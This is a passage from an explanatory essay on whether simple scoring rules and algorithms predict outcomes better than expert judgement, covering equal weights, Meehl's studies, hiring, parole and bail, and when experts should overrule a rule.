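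| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
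| Value of ellipses in a laboratory | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

Random weights did about as well on average as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better than the models in all five tasks. The judges' weights therefore added little beyond knowing whether each cue raised or lowered the prediction. Equal weights are bound to beat the average random set, because averaging the random sets cancels their individual errors and leaves equal weights.

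The ellipses are the hardest case for a defender of configural judgement. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were its size, eccentricity and greyness, so the effect of each feature depended on the other two. People who practised with feedback after every trial reached .84. Adding up the three features gave .97, because a higher value on any feature always raised the ellipse's value.

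In three of the tasks, equal weights even beat weights fitted to outcomes. A regression fits chance patterns in the sample as well as real relationships, and the chance patterns do not recur in new cases. Wainer points out that equal weights do not depend on the sample, so a few odd cases cannot distort them. Exam boards have long relied on this when they give each question a mark and add up the marks.

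Experts are still needed to identify the variables that go into a rule. Dawes reports that in Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, the doctors' overall ratings of severity had practically no correlation with how long patients survived, but a regression on the cues that the same doctors had coded from the slides did predict survival. The doctors could see which cues mattered but combined them poorly. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the hard part is choosing the right variables, which then only need to be added up.

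### How little the weights matter

Suppose an office has three standardised cues that correlate .3 with one another, and .5, .4 and .3 with the outcome. The best weights are about .39, .25 and .11, so the best cue should count nearly four times as much as the worst. A rule with these weights has a validity of about .57. With equal weights, the validity is the sum of the three correlations divided by the standard deviation of the total:

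(.5 + .4 + .3) / √(3 + 6 × .3) = 1.2 / √4.8 ≈ .55

Ignoring a fourfold difference in importance lowers the rule's correlation with the outcome by about .02. Even if the office got the weights backwards, giving .11 to the best cue and .39 to the worst, the rule would still reach .47. An expert who used the best weights with a consistency of .8, and had no insight beyond them, would reach only .46.

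The weights matter so little partly because small errors in them barely reduce accuracy. Wainer shows that when cues are uncorrelated, the share of variance a rule loses is the sum of the squared errors in its weights, so an error of .1 in one weight loses 1 per cent of the variance and an error of .2 loses 4 per cent. Decision researchers call this a *flat maximum* because accuracy hardly changes near the best weights.

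Correlations between the cues also help. Suppose one office counts the test double and another counts grades double. If test scores and grades are unrelated, the two offices' scores correlate .80. If test scores and grades correlate .3, the offices' scores correlate .89, because applicants who are strong on one cue tend to be strong on the other, so it matters less which one counts more.

### When adding up goes wrong

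If the correlation between tests and grades were instead −.5, the scores from those two offices would correlate only .50. Selection can produce a negative correlation like this. If a department admits people with either high test scores or high grades, its students with weaker test scores will tend to have better grades. The choice of weights then has a large effect on who ranks highest.

Giving a cue the wrong sign does more harm than giving it the wrong weight. In the example with three cues, subtracting the weakest cue instead of adding it lowers the validity of the equally weighted rule from .55 to .39. Subtracting the strongest cue lowers it to .13.

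Adding cues also fails when a high value on one cue is favourable in some cases and unfavourable in others. An analyst can sometimes fix this by recoding the cue. For example, when both fever and hypothermia are dangerous, body temperature is a poor cue, but distance from normal temperature works well. If the direction depends on another cue, as it did when Slovic's Broker A judged dividends, the rule needs a term for the combination of the two cues.

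Choosing the wrong cues can reduce validity more than choosing the wrong weights. If the office in the example never recorded its best cue, the best possible weights on the other two would give a validity of only .44. Irrelevant cues also make equal weights less accurate. Adding a fourth cue that is unrelated to everything else lowers their validity from .55 to .50, whereas a regression with plenty of data would give that cue a weight near zero. Something similar may explain why equal weights did relatively badly on Goldberg's patients. With all 11 scales they reached .34, but Goldberg's formula, which adds three scales and subtracts two, reached .44. His formula also weights its scales equally, so its advantage came from which scales he chose and whether he added or subtracted each one.

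Experts can help write a good scoring rule even if they cannot state the exact weight they give each cue. However, the rule may be seriously worse if they rely on a cue they cannot name.

### Random weights in hiring

Most of Dawes's judges were students, and his clinicians had only test scores to go on. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, ran a similar test on professionals doing their normal work. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies, using interviews, group discussions, tests and work exercises. They rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. The criterion was supervisors' ratings of job performance.

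Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings in several ways. In one simulation, they drew a random set of positive weights and used it for every candidate. In another, they drew new weights for each candidate to imitate a judge with no consistency. They repeated each simulation 10,000 times.

| Method | Financial company (231 candidates) | Food retailer, 1980–88 (195) | Food retailer, 1989–99 (421) |
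|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall rating | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| One random set for all candidates (average) | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Simple sum | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Best weights, fitted to the same candidates | .25 | .40 | .30 |

A single random set of weights beat the experts in 77 per cent of the simulations at the financial company, and in every simulation for both groups at the food retailer. The experts may also have had information about the candidates beyond the seven ratings, such as details from their CVs, which would make their results more disappointing.

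The 77 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulations varied the weights but always used the same 231 candidates. With so few people, a difference between .17 and .18 means nothing. The gap at the food retailer is much more convincing, though it is less clear that it arose because individual experts were inconsistent, as Yu and Kuncel interpret it. Between 23 and 30 assessors rated each group, typically with fewer than 15 candidates apiece. If some were more generous than others, or cared more about leadership, their pooled ratings would look erratic even if each assessor had been consistent. The company would lose accuracy either way. Adding up the seven ratings would remove the differences in weighting and any extra generosity in the overall rating, but not generosity in the seven ratings themselves.

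### Are the weights arbitrary?

There is often no good reason for grades to count for 40 per cent rather than 35. But if each cue is counted in the right direction and the cues tend to go together, the choice hardly affects how well the rule predicts across all applicants. An office can't avoid choosing weights by returning to holistic judgement, because its readers still give some cues more influence than others. They do so without writing the weights down, and may change them from one file to the next.

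The choice of weights can still matter a great deal to an individual applicant. In the example with three cues, scores from the equal weights and the best weights correlate .96. But if the scores follow a bell curve and the office admits a fifth of its applicants, the two rules would give about one place in six to different people. Most of those applicants are close to the cut-off, and the office has little basis for telling them that either rule was the right one.

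Some weights express what people value, which regression cannot find. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one that would be better at stopping an attacker, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. As Dawes recounts, the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate each bullet for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The city council accepted the bullet that scored best, which had more stopping power than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure.

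Equal weights in effect counted harm twice and stopping power once, because the experts' ratings for serious injury and for risk to bystanders were almost identical. A police officer who thought harm and stopping power should count equally could reasonably have objected. But all except eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any weights that favoured more stopping power and less harm would have led to one of those eight.

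## Experts and rules compared on the same cases

A scoring rule with sensible weights may still be less accurate than an expert who notices something the rule leaves out. Step 4 of the defence is that experts notice such things well enough to be more accurate overall. Researchers have tested this claim since the 1920s by having experts and formulas predict the same outcomes and comparing their accuracy.

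### What makes a comparison fair

In 1954, Meehl set two main ground rules for these comparisons, as Dawes and colleagues explain. The expert and the formula should use the same information, and researchers should not test a formula on the cases used to set its weights.

Experts and rules also have to predict for the same people. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to judge a case but the formula had to predict for everyone. Clinicians might otherwise have looked better just by skipping the hard cases.

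Finally, neither the experts nor the rule should influence the outcome or how it is judged. If a psychiatrist predicts that a patient will become violent, nurses may take precautions that prevent the violence, making a good prediction look like a mistake. Staff who later judge how the patient did against their own prediction may see what they expected to see, which can make a wrong prediction look right.

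Researchers have often failed to give the expert and the formula equal information, and the difference has nearly always favoured the expert. In most of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the expert had all the information the formula used plus more, such as an interview. None of the studies gave the formula more information than the expert. When an expert wins such a comparison, the extra information may be the reason, and adding it to the formula might reverse the result. But these unequal comparisons are a good test of step 4, which is about the value of what the rule leaves out.

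### The studies Meehl had in 1954

The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl knew of dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people on parole from Illinois prisons. For each person he took 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. When this count predicted success, it was right 76 per cent of the time, slightly less often than two prison psychiatrists (85 and 80 per cent). When it predicted failure, it was right 69 per cent of the time, while the psychiatrists were right only 30 and 51 per cent of the time. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided.

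In a 1943 study at the University of Minnesota, Theodore Sarbin compared how well an equation and experienced counsellors predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students. A clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude score into the equation. The counsellors had both figures, along with further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. For the 89 women, the equation's validity was .70 and the counsellors' was .69. For the 73 men, the figures were .45 and .35. Meehl treated this as a draw in his book, but Grove and Meehl later counted the men's result as a significant win for the equation. With so few men, the gap could be chance, but the counsellors did not beat the equation in either group, despite their extra information.

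A third study, published by Wittman in 1941, had a much more one-sided result. It compared a 30-item scale with psychiatrists' forecasts of how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. According to figures Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale was right for about 81 per cent of patients and the psychiatrists for about 45 per cent. A staff meeting judged the outcomes, and any bias this introduced should have favoured the psychiatrists. Many of the scale's items were psychiatric impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, so its advantage did not come from using only hard facts.

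Meehl counted between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better, and a later correction to the statistics changed the exception to a tie. Extracts in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* show that Meehl's conclusion was cautious. Nearly all the studies concerned predictions of success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis. Some tested an equation on the same people whose data had been used to set its weights. Many gave little information about the clinicians' skill, and Meehl saw no reason to treat "an otherwise undescribed Bavarian physician" as representative of the profession.

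### From 20 studies to 136

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was on average about 10 per cent more accurate than clinical prediction. It was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Grove and Meehl had already published a count from the same project. Mechanical prediction was more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. Grove and Meehl counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was at least as large as that between 60 and 50 per cent correct, or between validities of .57 and .50.

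If the two methods were equally good, each should have won about 36 of the 72 studies that had a winner. The clinicians won only eight, and those eight had no obvious feature in common, such as a field or a type of clinician, so they are not evidence of an area where experts reliably do better. Grove and Meehl attributed these wins to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. Experience made little or no difference to how clinicians compared with the formula.

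Nearly half the studies were draws, so it would be an exaggeration to say that formulas usually beat experts. But the claim in step 4 is that experts are *more* accurate, and a draw in which the expert had more information is also evidence against it.

In 2006 Ægisdóttir and colleagues pooled 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. In the most stringent sample, of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13 per cent more accurate than the practitioners. According to a summary by Palo Alto University, the advantage was 17 per cent for predictions of violent or criminal behaviour. The two reviews probably share many studies, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

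### Hiring and admissions

The meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues is closer to the admissions officer's work. It covers 17 studies, with 25 samples of employees or students, in which experts and a mechanical method combined information about the same kinds of qualities. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and often had information that the mechanical method lacked.

Some studies tested a formula on the same people used to fit it, so Kuncel and colleagues applied two corrections that lowered its estimated validity. The milder correction estimates how well the formula would predict with weights that an office had refined over many years. The stricter one estimates how well weights fitted to one group of applicants would predict for the next group.

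| Criterion | Samples | Holistic | Mechanical, milder correction | Mechanical, stricter correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grades | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

For job performance, Kuncel and colleagues describe the difference as an improvement of more than 50 per cent. That figure compares two correlations (.44 is 57 per cent more than .28), so it does not mean that 50 per cent more decisions would be right. Suppose half of all applicants would do well in a job and a firm hires the top 30 per cent. If scores and performance follow bell curves, about 71 of every 100 people hired would do well with a validity of .44, and about 63 with a validity of .28. If the firm hired by lottery, 50 would do well.

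The stricter correction removes the whole advantage for advancement and for other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree. Experts may have had some help in predicting advancement, because if managers read the assessors' reports before deciding whom to promote, the assessors partly determined the outcome they were predicting.

The evidence is also limited and old. Nineteen of the 25 samples date from before 1990, and none is later than 2003. The result for other academic outcomes includes holistic judgements of only 161 students. Before correction, the mechanical method had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, though sometimes by as little as .01. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings had a correlation of .74 and the formula .54.

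### Doctors and diagnostic rules

Experts do much better in some medical comparisons. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies in which doctors and a diagnostic rule judged the same patients and later tests or follow-up showed who had the disease. The studies made 46 comparisons, most of them for blood clots, sore throats or ankle and foot fractures. Researchers had developed every rule on patients other than those in the comparison.

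Sanders and colleagues looked at how many patients each method cleared, meaning classified as not having the disease, and how many of those patients actually had it. A good method clears many patients and misses few cases. No rule did better than the doctors on both measures.

The doctors and the rule tied in 17 of the 46 comparisons, and in 4 others each did better on one measure. In 9, the rule cleared more patients and missed a similar share of cases. In the remaining 16, the doctors did better on at least one measure and no worse on the other.

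Part of the explanation is that doctors and rules draw the line in different places. In a study of 607 patients with a suspected clot in the lung, researchers tried two cut-offs for the Wells score, a widely used points system:

| Method | Patients cleared | Cleared patients who had a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' judgement | 73% | 6.3% |
| Wells score, cautious cut-off | 54% | 4.0% |
| Wells score, less cautious cut-off | 74% | 5.5% |

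With the cautious cut-off, the score missed fewer clots but led to many more people being tested. With the other cut-off, it did about as well as the doctors. Which cut-off is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a clot than to scan a healthy patient. Validity avoids this problem because it is a correlation, which can be calculated without choosing a cut-off.

Different cut-offs cannot explain every result. In a study of 1,038 patients, doctors cleared 43 per cent of patients and the revised Geneva score, another rule for lung clots, cleared 26 per cent. Of the patients cleared by the rule, 13.0 per cent had a clot, compared with 7.6 per cent of those cleared by the doctors. If the rule had differed from the doctors only in using a stricter cut-off, a smaller share of the patients it cleared would have had clots.

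These doctors had advantages that a parole board or an admissions committee lacks. They had examined the patient, and in 33 of the 46 comparisons they had collected information in a structured way, which may have improved their judgement. Emergency doctors also tend to learn sooner whether they were right. However, Sanders and colleagues judged that 27 of the 31 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Some of the flaws may have favoured the rules, since researchers who calculated a score afterwards could have known the diagnosis.

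### A parole board in Pennsylvania

Dawes and colleagues describe a 1982 study by John Carroll and others of parole decisions in Pennsylvania. An interviewer read the reports on each prisoner, met the prisoner, rated the risk of future crime and made a recommendation. The board made final decisions in 743 cases and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. It released about 85 per cent of the prisoners.

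Within a year, the board considered about a quarter of the parolees to have failed, for reasons such as a new offence or a breach of parole conditions. The interviewers' ratings barely predicted failure, with a highest correlation of .06. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rules broken in the past year reached .22. Among parolees convicted of new crimes, the interviewers' ratings of how likely they were to assault someone correlated .27 with the seriousness of the crime. Whether the person had ever used heroin correlated .45 with seriousness.

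The formula still predicted poorly, at .22, and other studies of reoffending have been more favourable to human judges. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) reports that, in Grove and colleagues' meta-analysis, all three reoffending studies that measured accuracy found people and formulas about equally accurate.

The interviewers' defenders can point out that the results exclude the 15 per cent of prisoners whom the board kept inside. If these were the most dangerous, the results leave out the interviewers' best judgements. As a rough calculation, suppose the ratings followed a bell curve and had a true validity of .22 across all the prisoners, and the board refused parole to the 15 per cent with the worst ratings. The correlation among those released would then be about .18, three times what Carroll and colleagues found.

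If the ratings worked equally well across the whole range, the absence of unreleased prisoners from the data cannot explain the poor result. But the parole data cannot rule out that interviewers could recognise only the few most dangerous prisoners and could not tell the rest apart, which would also produce a correlation near zero among those released.

### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

Missing outcomes are an even bigger problem when researchers want to know what would happen if a formula made the decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a learned model with New York City judges who decided which defendants to release before trial. The researchers could see new crimes only among the defendants the judges released.

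Computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, a model trained only on the outcomes that human decisions allow us to see estimates risk for those cases, while its users want to know the risk for all cases. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper, but 30 behave threateningly in court. The judge jails those 30 and releases the other 70, of whom 7 commit a crime. A model trained on the released defendants will estimate everyone's risk at 10 per cent. If 15 of the jailed defendants would also have offended, a court that relied on the model to release all 100 would see 22 of them commit a crime instead of the 10 it expected.

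Differences between judges offer a partial solution if the judges receive similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers know what happened to all 90 defendants the lenient judge released. They can use the model to select 10 of those 90 to jail, then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the 80 the strict judge released. This tests the model's choices without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done. The method can only test decisions to jail more people, because nobody knows what the defendants jailed by the lenient judge would have done if released.

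*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, explains that the extra people jailed by strict judges in Kleinberg and colleagues' data came from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than mainly from the riskiest defendants. In simulations, the model's choices could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

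Those headline figures are estimates, because the simulations infer what jailed defendants would have done from what happened to released defendants with similar records. They also depend on what a court should try to prevent. *Man and machine* describes another analysis of the same data in which the effect of replacing all the judges' decisions depended on assumptions about policy preferences. The finding about strict judges depends less on guesswork. If judges were using what they saw in court to identify dangerous people, the extra defendants jailed by stricter judges would probably be mainly the riskiest ones, unless the model's risk estimates were badly wrong.

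Recent work has concentrated on correcting for the missing outcomes. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used New York's nearly random assignment of cases to bail judges, and their corrected models predicted misconduct more accurately. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) compared five ways of handling Pennsylvania defendants who were denied bail, for whom no one could observe whether they would have turned up for trial if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the same difficulty arises wherever an institution screens people in or out.

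### Did the experts have a fair chance?

Some comparisons do give people an artificial task. In a study by Dressel and Farid, 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that they were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS, a risk tool that courts use. The small gap reflects poorly on COMPAS, but the participants were not judges and never saw a defendant. The objection that the task is artificial has less force against the parole study or Sarbin's, in which professionals interviewed people before making predictions about them.

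Experts can also look better in artificial conditions than in practice. In one of the ankle studies that Sanders and colleagues reviewed, doctors probably knew that every patient would have an X-ray anyway. They said that 62 per cent did not need one, whereas the standard Ottawa ankle rules cleared only 24 per cent. Both missed very few fractures. In a French randomised trial, where the decision determined who had an X-ray, doctors using their own judgement X-rayed 99.6 per cent of patients, compared with 79 per cent for doctors using the Ottawa rules.

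Another complaint is that researchers compare formulas with average experts. Meehl's book describes a study by Melton in which 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-cue equation, and the other three beat it by margins that could have been chance. At Harvard in 1936, one of three members of the dean's office did slightly better than an equation, but that could also have been chance. Some experts may be better than the available rule, but an expert who beats it once may just have been lucky. To show that they are better, they would need to keep beating it on new cases.

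In many studies, experts had the coded cues that the formula used and the rest of the file, yet did no better than the formula. These results cannot be explained by the reason defenders of judgement also give for formulas winning, which is that researchers reduce the case to a few coded cues. In a 1989 study of intensive care, however, a doctor who had examined the patients predicted outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the doctor may have noticed useful signs that the system did not include. They add that APACHE-II's successor, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than doctors' judgement.

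The last objection is that formulas beat experts at predicting the wrong outcomes, such as first-year grades. Kuncel and colleagues' results partly support this, because experts came closest to the formulas on advancement and on academic outcomes other than grades. Even there, experts only matched the formulas on average under the stricter correction. An admissions committee that says it selects future leaders may be right, but showing this would require recording the committee's ratings, following the students for decades and checking whether a formula using the same files would have predicted leadership just as well.

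## When an expert should overrule the rule

A rule that predicts better than experts on average still gets many cases wrong, and an expert who could spot its mistakes would improve on it. Meehl gave an example in his 1954 book. A formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg and so should overrule the formula. In a *broken-leg case* like this one, a person knows a rare, decisive fact that the rule does not include.

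### Why the broken leg is persuasive

Broken legs are rare, so whoever built the formula had little reason to include them and too few cases to estimate a weight for them. Because the formula does not include the leg, an observer who adjusts the prediction for it is not counting the same fact twice. Anyone can check the break by looking at the plaster cast. The break is also decisive, since people who have just broken a leg hardly ever go out to see a film that evening.

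The closer a rule's prediction is to certainty, the stronger the evidence an expert needs to overrule it. Suppose a rule gives an applicant an 80 per cent chance of graduating, which is odds of 4 to 1. An admissions officer who knows a further fact about the applicant should predict failure only if that fact is more than four times as common among similar applicants who fail as among those who graduate. If the rule gives a 95 per cent chance, the fact has to be more than 19 times as common.

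A broken leg easily passes this test, but the officer's sense that a paid coach wrote the essay almost certainly doesn't. Even if the officer is right, coached applicants would have to fail far more often than others with the same score to justify overruling the rule.

### How often overrides must be right

Suppose a rule predicts whether each of 1,000 students will graduate and is right about 800 of them. An expert reviews the predictions and reverses 100. As there are only two possible outcomes, the expert is right exactly when the rule was wrong. Each correct override adds one correct prediction and each mistaken override removes one. If *h* of the 100 overrides are right, the number of correct predictions is

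800 + h − (100 − h) = 700 + 2h

| Correct overrides out of 100 | Correct predictions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 740 |
| 50 | 800 |
| 60 | 820 |
| 100 | 900 |

To improve on the rule, the expert has to be right in more than half of the overrides. An expert who picked cases at random would be right in only a fifth of them, because the rule is wrong for a fifth of the students. To break even, the expert has to find cases in which the rule is wrong two and a half times as often as usual.

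It is harder for an expert to improve on a more accurate rule by overriding it. If the rule were 95 per cent accurate, it would make only 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, so an expert who overrode it 100 times would have to catch all 50 mistakes just to break even. An expert who overrode it ten times would need to be right only five times to break even.

The target of one half assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In a neonatal unit, missing an infection might be nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary blood test. A nurse would then need to be right more than one time in ten to justify ordering a test that the rule doesn't call for, but more than nine times in ten to justify cancelling one that it does. A hospital could reasonably let nurses add tests on a hunch but not cancel them.

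### Who goes last

An organisation can combine an expert with a rule in two ways. The expert can see the rule's score and then decide, or rate the case first so that the rule can use that rating as one more cue.

Letting experts decide when to follow a rule worked poorly in the early experiments. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1968 study in which Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis. The rule was right about 70 per cent of the time, and the experts who used it as they saw fit did worse. Hal Arkes, Dawes and a colleague later ran a similar experiment on baseball. They told people that, of two candidates for a most valuable player award, the one whose team finished higher had won 70 per cent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball chose correctly less often than people who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Both groups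 would have done better by following it every time.

Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2021), in *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures*, found the same pattern in two experiments with 150 and 192 students. Participants predicted applicants' first-year university grades from school grades, test scores and personal statements. In one condition they could adjust a statistical model's predictions, freely in the first experiment and within limits in the second. The unadjusted model was more accurate both times, and the adjusted predictions were about as valid as purely holistic ones. A German article on hiring, *Valide und ethische Personalauswahlentscheidungen brauchen transparente Entscheidungsregeln* (2025), concludes instead that adjusting a rule's predictions leads to better decisions than combining all the information holistically.

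Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five business forecasting problems. In all five, combining a statistical model with a manager's forecast beat using either alone. On average, the combination explained 9 percentage points more of the variance than the better of the two. They also assessed a version that gave the model and the manager equal weight.

A weak judge can improve a stronger formula in this way. Suppose a formula has a validity of .5, an expert's ratings have a validity of .3, and the two correlate .2 with each other. Adding them with equal weights, after standardising both, gives

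(.5 + .3) / √(2 + 2 × .2) ≈ .52

But if the expert's ratings correlate .6 with the formula's scores, the best weight for the expert is zero, because the scores already contain everything in the ratings that helps to predict the outcome. Weighting the two equally would then lower validity to about .45. With enough past cases, the organisation can use a regression to find out which situation it is in. Dawes and colleagues suggest testing even an interviewer's overall liking for a candidate this way.

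These studies don't allow a clean comparison of the two orders, because Blattberg and Hoch's managers had inside information that the models lacked, while Goldberg's experts judged from the same personality-test profiles as the rule. Meehl's example also shows a weakness in the second order. If the formula gives the man a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema and the observer gives him none, averaging the two gives 45 per cent, which is absurd for someone with a broken leg. Entering ratings as cues suits information that experts often have, but experts still need to override the rule when they know a rare and decisive fact.

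### Forecasters who adjust their models

Many companies use the first order every day. A computer forecasts demand for each product and a planner then adjusts the forecast, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and concluded that planners adjusted them too often. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found in a fuller analysis that raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it. Upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, which suggests optimism about sales. A planner responding only to real exceptions would have no reason to err mostly in one direction.

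Economists who forecast the whole economy have done better. The Boston Fed's *Man vs. Model?* (1990) compared models' forecasts before and after economists adjusted them. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with significant exceptions. One plausible reason is that economists read about a strike or a new tax before it shows up in the data their models use.

### Recruiters who overruled a test

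*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) is a larger study of overrides in ordinary work. It covers 15 firms that hired people for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but let recruiters hire whomever they preferred. The median worker left after 99 days, so the main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Introducing the test increased the length of stay by about a quarter.

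Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired someone with a worse colour while passing over someone with a better one. On average, the 445 recruiters made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made. Recruiters whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time than those hired by colleagues at the same location who had similar applicants. If recruiters had mostly been acting on good private information, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer.

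Some passed-over applicants got a job at the same firm a month or more later, which allowed a more direct comparison. Greens who had lost out to a red applicant stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red, and yellows who had lost out to a red stayed about 12 per cent longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed 4 per cent longer than the yellow, but that difference could be due to chance.

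The recruiters might have been choosing faster workers over more loyal ones. Hoffman and colleagues checked this in six firms that recorded output per hour, and found no sign that exceptions raised it. A more serious problem is that the data did not include job offers. A recruiter who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would seem to have overruled the test. But the result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires.

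The recruiters did not usually work with the people they hired, and the job was a single repetitive task done alone. Recruiters filling more complex jobs may have more useful private information. The study also does not show that every exception was a mistake, because a recruiter with a poor overall record may still have made some good exceptions.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared 62 individual bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations. They went against 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

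A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may simply be more willing to accept risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They estimated the missing outcomes of jailed defendants from the records of judges who released nearly everyone below a given risk score. This works because cases reached the judges almost at random.

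On average, the judges' overrides raised by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Ninety per cent did worse than the algorithm, but the other 10 per cent did better.

The better judges had similar experience to the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, in similar cases, but they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues also built something close to a model of the judge by predicting each group's decisions from the information that the algorithm used. Both groups went beyond that information, which made the better judges more accurate than their model and the others less accurate than theirs.

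In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that arrest, however vivid, gave almost no information about the next defendant.

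Much of the private information that helped the better judges was probably on paper, where a clerk could code it, rather than in subtle impressions from the courtroom. Judges in this city generally made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. The better judges' success is good evidence that the algorithm lacked some useful cues, but weaker evidence that only a judge could use them.

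### Experts working with AI

Overriding a learned model is harder to justify than overriding a simple rule when the model is more accurate, because it leaves fewer mistakes for an expert to correct. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal and others in which professional radiologists received an AI system's predictions. On average, the predictions made the radiologists more likely to decide correctly only when they also had contextual information about the patient.

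A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

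Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative AI. They used AI agents to find studies and extract the results, with only small human checks, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Some of that shortfall may be an artefact, because choosing whichever did better in each experiment also selects for good luck. Still, generative AI has not removed the problem that the earlier review found. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, though this comparison was exploratory.

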